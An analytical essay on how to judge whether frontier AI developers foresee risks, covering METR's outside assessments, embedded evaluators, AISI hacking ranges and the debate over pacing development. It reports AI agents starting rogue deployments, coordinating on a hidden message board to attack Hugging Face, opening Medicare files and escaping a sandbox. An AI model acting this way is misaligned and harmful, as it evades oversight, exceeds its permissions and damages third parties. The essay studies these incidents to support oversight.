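Public measurements are the easiest to check, but they can be very imprecise. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If time horizons double every 89 days, the two ends of that interval are about eight months of progress apart.

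Developers' own figures are more convincing when they make the developer look bad. A company has little reason to invent a safety failure, so a failure it reports probably happened. But a short list of reported failures is much weaker evidence that few occurred. Mowshowitz found Anthropic's August Risk Report moderately reassuring, but only assuming the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Impressive capability figures are harder to interpret, because results that attract investors can also worry regulators.

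Expert judgement is good at showing where people disagree. @IT's *AI開発が“壊滅的な結末”につながる可能性は* (2025), a Japanese news report, describes a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight AI experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would speed up at least threefold by 2029. Ten superforecasters gave 8%. For an AI-caused crisis on the scale of COVID-19, the experts' median was 18.5% and the superforecasters' was 0.3%, and the gap remained even when both groups assumed faster progress. They disagreed much more about the effects of fast AI progress than about whether it would happen. A government could use this disagreement to decide what to investigate, but the crisis estimates differ about sixtyfold, which makes them a poor basis for a threshold.

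Analogies, such as the criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, suggest procedures but don't show that they work for AI. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that AI risk management can't wait for the maturity of older industries, which could take decades to reach. He compares if-then commitments to an early version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. On this view, critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions. This is sensible advice for a first version, provided companies explain their revisions, since some have used revisions to weaken their commitments.

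### Questions to put to an outside assessment

An assessor's independence depends on the terms of the work as well as on the assessor's character. METR is a useful case because it has worked under several sets of terms and published many of them. In METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation proposes that developers work with it to produce public evidence on three subjects:

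- alignment, including what internal incidents reveal and whether training may be suppressing the evidence of worse behaviour
- control, or whether a company's AI agents could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them
- how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company

The next table applies six questions to three of METR's arrangements. The rest of this section describes each of them.

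| Question | Review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report | Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Researchers inside Anthropic since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the scope? | Largely Anthropic, whose report METR was reviewing | METR, working out the process with the companies | METR, across models, safety practices and risk management |
| What did the assessor see? | A non-public supplement and answers to questions | The best internal models, with their raw reasoning, and company data | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see |
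| Who could redact? | Anthropic, which removed nothing | Each company, for its own information | Anthropic, in narrow categories |
| Could the company block publication? | Yes | No, but it could withdraw beforehand | No |
| Who paid? | METR's donors | METR's donors | METR's donors, with office space and laptops from Anthropic |
| Could METR disclose the redactions? | Yes | Yes, where it judged them highly relevant | Yes, and say whether they were justified |

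If an assessor can't say that a conclusion rests on redacted material, readers will assume the published argument is complete. They may then reject a sound conclusion because the published evidence for it is thin, or accept a weak one without knowing that nobody else can check it.

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Its dependence on developers for access is probably a bigger problem than the value of these tokens. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could presumably pay for a good deal of testing, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek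 and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

### A right answer on weak evidence

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (8 May 2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

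The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered a 40% chance as well as a 1% chance. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have looked reassuring and unanimous.

Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received of these conversations, though it noted that following up only on worrying answers can bias a survey. The wording may also have biased the answers, since the questions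 in the key table were about abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR considered the small sample and the leading wording minor problems. It was more concerned about the coarse answers, the miscount and a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had treated the lack of full automation as enough to make the risk low, but AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction. This gap proved important because Anthropic's progress had, by METR's later estimate, been about twice as fast since October 2025. The acceleration had therefore probably begun before the February report, even if AI was not yet its main cause.

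METR agreed that the risk was low based on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. This was reasonable evidence in May, but a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have months of public use to rely on.

A developer can reach the right conclusion even if its evidence would not have revealed a danger. Suppose five models in 100 are dangerous. A company that calls every model safe without looking will be right 95 times and will miss all five dangerous ones. A better test is whether the company's evidence would have looked different if the model had been dangerous. These survey answers might have looked much the same. Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but it did not show that it would have noticed a model for which the answer was different.

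Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the information that revealed the miscount, and METR expected the company to correct it. METR also recommended letting respondents answer with any percentage, surveying more people, and tracking leading indicators such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending. The review took 63 days from its official start to publication. By then METR had tested Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the review did not cover.

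### Assessing several companies together

When reviewers assess a company's own report, the company chooses which argument they assess. METR had planned something broader since at least the previous autumn. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes periodic assessments of individual companies that would inform a judgement on whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of loss of control.

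The first attempt was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what could become public, and then wrote the industry report.

METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could carry out), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected this to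 change substantially within months.

The attack on Hugging Face that July is a partial check on this conclusion. OpenAI had started the evaluation itself, so the attack was not strictly a rogue deployment. But the agents organised on a hidden message board, broke into another company and were soon discovered, which fits METR's description fairly well.

The arrangement was less independent than the absence of a veto suggests. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing its results. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusion. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says that it stands by its findings, but that it challenged redactions only when it had a fairly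 strong case, because it needs good relations with developers. One reader commented that the "evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

These compromises probably made the report possible, but they also made it less useful to anyone who has to decide which company to worry about. If one of the four had much weaker monitoring than the others, its customers and regulators would want to know which one.

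### Assessors inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with ongoing access to non-public information. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic put its version in place in October. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the researchers have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. METR can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

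The statement "Anthropic has outside evaluators" can describe very different amounts of independence, because the evaluators work at three levels. METR is so far the only one at the highest level. Those at the middle level get less information but may publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

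Small teams had already found real flaws during short visits. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. In October it reported similar results from OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research had also spent three weeks.

Finding flaws is easier than showing that few remain. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and a process developed over decades. He would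 judge Anthropic by whether the number of evaluators grows with the capability of its models. John Strand, another security specialist quoted in the article, calls the arrangement exactly the oversight people have been asking for.

Krell's objection seems right about coverage, though six people with good access can still learn far more than a large team without it. Another weakness of the comparison with banks is that a bank can't dismiss its inspectors, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

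OpenAI's commitment is harder to assess. Transluce's six-week pilot is too short to count as continuing access. In December, Mowshowitz described OpenAI as allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". To match Anthropic's arrangement, OpenAI would need to give assessors continuing access and the right to publish findings it dislikes.

### An accord for companies and a register for auditors

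On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The 2025 text of a California bill, AB 1405, provides for a public register in which AI auditors enrol with a state agency, and for a way to report an auditor's misconduct.

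| | White House Accord | California's register |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Six companies | AI auditors |
| What it adds | A promise to use an outside auditor | A public record of who the auditors are |
| What it leaves open | What happens if a company breaks its promise | Whether a developer has to hire an auditor at all |

The accord and the register would work better together, because under the accord alone a company could choose an undemanding auditor without legal penalty, and with only a register, a qualified auditor might have no frontier developer to audit. Illinois will require audits by law from 2028, but somebody still has to decide what a competent audit includes. Being on a register or signing an accord doesn't settle the six questions above. A paid auditor who wants to be hired again may also be under more pressure than METR.

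### How much to publish

Giving assessors more access makes it harder to decide what to publish, because they learn more that could help a competitor. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment made its work harder to check, but judged that explaining the speed-up to competitors would be worse.

METR had recognised a similar conflict earlier in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which said that transparency sometimes trades off against security and that developers need not share everything about their models. METR wanted developers to publish their policies for scaling up, disclosing dangerous capabilities and reducing risks. It also wanted much stronger protection for whistleblowers, who can tell outsiders if a company ignores its policies.

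Attackers can also target assessors. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but every organisation that holds a developer's secrets adds to the risk of a leak.

The case for publishing more is that even a careful assessor can be wrong. METR was unsure what might slow Anthropic's research, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points. Other specialists might have found an error or settled a disagreement, but they could not see most of the evidence. Anthropic, which chose the redactions, was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It may have chosen them for the reasons McCandlish gave, but readers cannot check.

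Developers could publish some numbers by default, such as the size of a speed-up, its uncertainty and the share of AI-written work that nobody reviews, and have to justify each exception. Bare numbers give competitors little to copy.

A developer could share the methods behind a speed-up with a smaller audience. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that Congress should want the full report, and supports a suggestion to subpoena Anthropic. A second assessor could also read the unredacted version and publish only whether it agrees and how confident it is. This would catch some errors without revealing the methods to competitors, though another organisation would have to keep them secret.

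Anthropic's October terms appear to allow more disclosure than those of the November assessment, which began earlier, was separate from the embedded arrangement, and let Anthropic redact anything in the report. UA.News lists the kinds of information that Anthropic can remove under the October terms, and only model architecture would obviously cover some causes of a speed-up. The first assessment of Anthropic's pace under these terms should show whether the company will let METR publish evidence that Anthropic withheld in November.

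## Telling informed progress from unchecked acceleration

An assessor who looks at forecasts, tests, thresholds, incidents and outside reviews will usually get mixed results. A developer may test its models well but disclose incidents late, or have a vague policy but a good record of holding models back. The verdict of informed progress or unchecked acceleration can depend on how the assessor combines these results.

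### Three ways to combine readings

Suppose an assessor scores two developers from 0 to 10 on each of the five questions. The scores are invented.

| Question | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Named the hazard and forecast its arrival | 10 | 6 |
| Had an early indicator | 9 | 6 |
| Agreed a response in advance | 9 | 6 |
| Responded in time | 0 | 6 |
| Let outsiders check | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 7.2 | 6.0 |
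| Lowest score | 0 | 6 |

Developer A has the better average, but it responded after the harm, so its excellent forecast protected nobody. Averaging wrongly treats the five answers as interchangeable.

A weakest-link rule takes the lowest score as the overall result. It catches A's zero but is very sensitive to scoring errors. If each of the five readings had an independent 10% chance of wrongly coming out as zero, a developer that did everything right would still fail 41% of the time.

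A structured argument sets out how the answers depend on each other, as a safety case does. For a single hazard, it might look like this:

```
prepared if:
    (useful forecast OR early indicator)
        AND agreed response
        AND response in time
or if:
    defences work without any warning
```

A forecast and an early indicator can partly replace each other because either can give a warning, but a warning only helps if someone responds to it. The last line covers cases such as a water utility whose pumps have no network connection, so remote hackers can't reach them whether or not anyone predicted the attack. Outside checking affects how much to trust the answers to the other questions, though it isn't a step in the argument.

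By this argument, A was unprepared because its response was late. The structured argument seems the best of the three methods, though someone who wants a particular verdict can build an argument to reach it. Assessors should therefore write the argument down before they see the readings.

### How much one reading should count

Each step in the argument needs evidence, and some evidence is much more informative than the rest. The *likelihood ratio* measures how informative a reading is. It is the probability of getting the reading if foresight is adequate, divided by the probability of getting it if foresight is inadequate. To update a verdict, the assessor multiplies the odds by this ratio:

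```
new odds = old odds × P(reading if adequate) / P(reading if inadequate)
```

The probabilities in the next table are also invented. The last column shows the probability that an assessor who started at 50% would assign after each reading alone.

| Reading | If adequate | If inadequate | Likelihood ratio | New probability of adequate foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has a published safety policy | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
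| It has none | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% |
| It withheld a release after a failed test | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 83% |
| It has never done so | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 36% |

A published policy is only weak evidence of care because most careless companies have one too. The lack of a policy is much stronger evidence of carelessness, since few careful companies would go without one. Withholding a release costs money, so careless companies seldom do it. The last row is ambiguous because it includes companies whose models never failed a test. The ratio for a company that released a model despite a failed test would be much lower than 0.56.

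Assessors can multiply ratios only if the readings are independent of one another, given whether foresight is adequate. Ten published documents at 1.19 each would appear to give a combined ratio of 5.6, higher than the ratio for the withheld release. But a company that has written one policy can easily write nine more, so the ten documents should count for little more than one.

How sure an assessor needs to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If wrongly trusting a developer would do nine times as much harm as wrongly delaying it, the assessor should trust it only when the probability that its progress is informed is above 90%. The published policy and the withheld release together raise that probability to about 86%, which is too low.

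Essays and speeches by chief executives also have ratios close to 1. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out principles for strict AI laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who agreed with many of the principles but wanted to judge the company by its actions. He said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

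Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responding to earlier criticism of the company's draft bill. He said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted and that the company would revise the wording on state laws. Bullock proposes a better test, in which someone writes the strong bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it. A company that privately wanted weak rules would find it much harder to endorse such a bill than to publish an essay.

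### Hacking ability in 2025 and 2026

Hacking is a good case for the five questions because government testers, developers and victims all left dated evidence. Much of it comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had spent two years studying more than 30 systems when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025.

AISI measures time horizons much as METR does, but for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes the models look weaker than they are but keeps the results comparable. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on this measure.

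In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

The institute also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for models to attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in April, Mythos became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. A later version of the model finished it in six of ten attempts. The network was small and had no defenders.

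OpenAI's safety framework has two levels for dangerous hacking ability, "High" and "Critical". The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) announced the first release that OpenAI treated as High, as a precaution.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates a doubling time of eight months |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as High for the first time |
| February | AISI revises its estimate to 4.7 months |
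| April | Mythos finishes "The Last Ones"; the earliest of Anthropic's three known breaches |
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent opens Medicare's files |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical |
| 1 December | AISI reports that Astra and its successor solved its hardest range |

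People had identified the hazard well before 2026 but judged its timing poorly. OpenAI went from High to Critical in a little under seven months. If hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, that was about 1.5 doublings. Someone still relying on the eight-month estimate would have expected 1.5 doublings to take almost a year, until late January 2027. This comparison is rough because OpenAI doesn't define its levels by task length. AISI had warned that its curve was not a prediction, but a government with nothing better would probably have used it as one.

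AISI also wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve "Zero Energy", a harder range it had spent five months building, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

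The range had stronger security than "The Last Ones", and AISI had not planted a way in. The models began with access to the network but no passwords for its main systems, and had to gain control of the research department's computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

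AISI calls these results a floor because better tools, a larger budget or human help could improve them. That is fair as a claim about the models' skill, but models could do worse against a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and an important Windows protection, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

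The record on early indicators is much better than the record on forecasts. In February, about two months before the earliest breach in the table, AISI nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time. By May, though, its smaller tasks had become too easy. Mythos succeeded every time at all six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, so AISI could tell that the old trend had broken but not what the new one was.

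OpenAI had agreed on responses in advance. The limits on Astra's hacking abilities came in time for its release, but the response came too late for the company's own testing. The attack on Hugging Face began 52 days before OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI identifies the models being tested as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

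The attack also came five months after the first High designation, so OpenAI already had reason to treat its models as capable of dangerous hacking. OpenAI still ran the hacking tests without the monitors that read the models' reasoning.

Outsiders could check part of this, but AISI's pre-release results did not become public until weeks after Astra's release began, and the Zero Energy results became public 89 days after it began. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models.

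Putting these answers into the structured argument gives two verdicts on OpenAI in the same year. Its release of Astra was reasonably well-informed progress, at least on hacking. Its internal testing that summer was unchecked acceleration, because the people who saw the warning signs didn't get the work stopped. Averaging the two into "partly prepared" would hide the failure whose effects reached Hugging Face.

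The wider world was less prepared than OpenAI's customers. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget identifies the UK department as the Department for Work and Pensions, which lost some online services for days. It is unclear which models the attackers used, so the attacks are weak evidence about any particular developer's foresight and better evidence that public bodies were late to prepare.

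### The case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats progress as unchecked when capabilities advance too fast for risk prevention to keep up. His evidence was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned group of agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

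METR's later assessment supports Amodei's first point, at least at Anthropic. The botnet forecast has a date but no probability, and it concerns what agents "could" do, so nobody will be able to score it well.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about misalignment from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more useful to study, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants developers to use the time for more careful operations, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

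Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination within democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian ones. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams reports that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days.

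In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,171 signatures, many AI company employees asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses game theory to explain why slowing down is difficult. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down.

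Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* argues that people with different views of the risk could sign the employees' letter because it did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Decoder reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders expect to need a way to slow development, but it is little help in deciding when anyone should use it.

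### The case for stopping

Other critics think a slower race is still unchecked. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 is not enough if nobody knows where the edge is, and he now thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to something closer to 85.

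Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the level he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, much closer to the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. These figures are upper limits, because the previous model can continue the research during each wait.

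In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that approving models case by case can't work, because nobody can reliably determine what a model might do. They warn of "safety-washing", in which companies continue dangerous development with official approval. Common Dreams reports both positions.

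Much of this disagreement depends on whether tests can show that a model is too dangerous. If they can, developers can continue until a model fails one, but if they can't, passing means little and the case for stopping before a failure is much stronger. The evidence in 2026 was mixed. OpenAI's tests caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, but its existing tests had missed the problems with the model that escaped its sandbox.

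Amodei calls a general stop "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes developers can build AI safely or how he would find out that he was wrong. A list of test results that would make Anthropic stop, for example, would be far more informative than the promise.

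### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest between countries. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China and exclude it from AI governance. Both responses are evidence that a worldwide slowdown would be hard to arrange, but neither shows that people understand the risks or can control them.

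Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that companies can handle the problem themselves. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that he cited Meta's decision to delay a model. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objected to Amodei's approach at a Paris conference in 2025 and said that safe development happens in the open. Huang's argument supports more outside checking, which is compatible with either a fast or a slow pace.

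Some people doubt that anyone can control the pace of AI development. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie as saying that people who think they can are "just deluding themselves". The pauses of 2026 show that one company can slow itself for a few weeks, but nobody has yet shown that a whole industry can do so for a year.

### Preparing without a forecast

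*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recommends relying less on prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread over decades as organisations gradually adopt it, and they prefer policies that work across many possible futures. Their priority is *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever form it takes. On this view, a society with good forecasts can still be unprepared if its hospitals and utilities have no working backups.

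The British response to the Zero Energy result supports part of this argument. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to keep tested backups, disconnect old systems they can't protect and fix security flaws within hours instead of days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh himself said none of this advice was new. Organisations that had already followed it would not have needed a forecast of Astra's abilities.

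A defence can also help against a threat its designers didn't have in mind. Cryptographers developed post-quantum encryption to withstand future quantum computers. In early December, the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to it after recent advances in cryptography whose details were still unclear. Mowshowitz concluded from this that AI will gain abilities people had not considered.

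Resilience still requires some prediction, since someone has to decide which defences to fund first. It also works poorly against harms that nobody can recover from. It deserves a larger share of effort than it gets against hacking, where organisations can restore systems from backups, but people would need to act on a warning much earlier in an engineered pandemic.

### Does a pause prove foresight?

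A company that has just had a public incident has strong reasons to pause, however badly it prepared, so Zuckerberg is wrong to treat a pause as proof that a developer knows what it is doing. If, to use invented figures, 80% of well-prepared companies and 70% of badly prepared ones would pause after such an incident, the likelihood ratio is only 1.14. A pause triggered by a threshold the company set in advance is much better evidence.

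Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A delay before pretraining could be strong evidence of foresight because the developer still has the most choices open at that point. But outsiders would need to know that the company had planned to start earlier and had the computing power ready. The METR researchers inside Anthropic may be able to check that.

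The 14-day wait is easier to verify but may be too short to reveal much. Even the brief visits in which METR's testers found flaws in companies' monitoring lasted three weeks.

A developer that never pauses may have had its safeguards ready. When a developer does pause, an assessor should ask what triggered the pause, what the developer did with the time, and what conditions had to be met before work resumed.

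### Does speed prove its absence?

As with thresholds, the test is whether the response is ready before the danger arrives. If hacking ability has to double twice between a warning and a serious danger, a hospital has 16 months to replace its old computers under AISI's first estimate of the doubling time and 9.4 months under its second. A replacement that took eight months would be done in time under either estimate, but one that took a year would be late under the second.

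A society can therefore close the gap by slowing AI down or by responding faster. Many organisations can fix software flaws in hours, particularly with AI to help find them. Other responses are much harder to speed up. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Illinois took about 20 months to get from a bill in committee to the start of its audit requirement. Where the only adequate response is a new law, slowing AI down may be the only way to have that law in force before the danger arrives.

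Fast progress is also a worse sign for foresight when it surprises the people whose job is to follow it. AISI expected Zero Energy to last beyond 2026, and METR's staff did not expect the acceleration they found at Anthropic. If equally fast progress had matched their forecasts, governments would at least have had dates to plan around.
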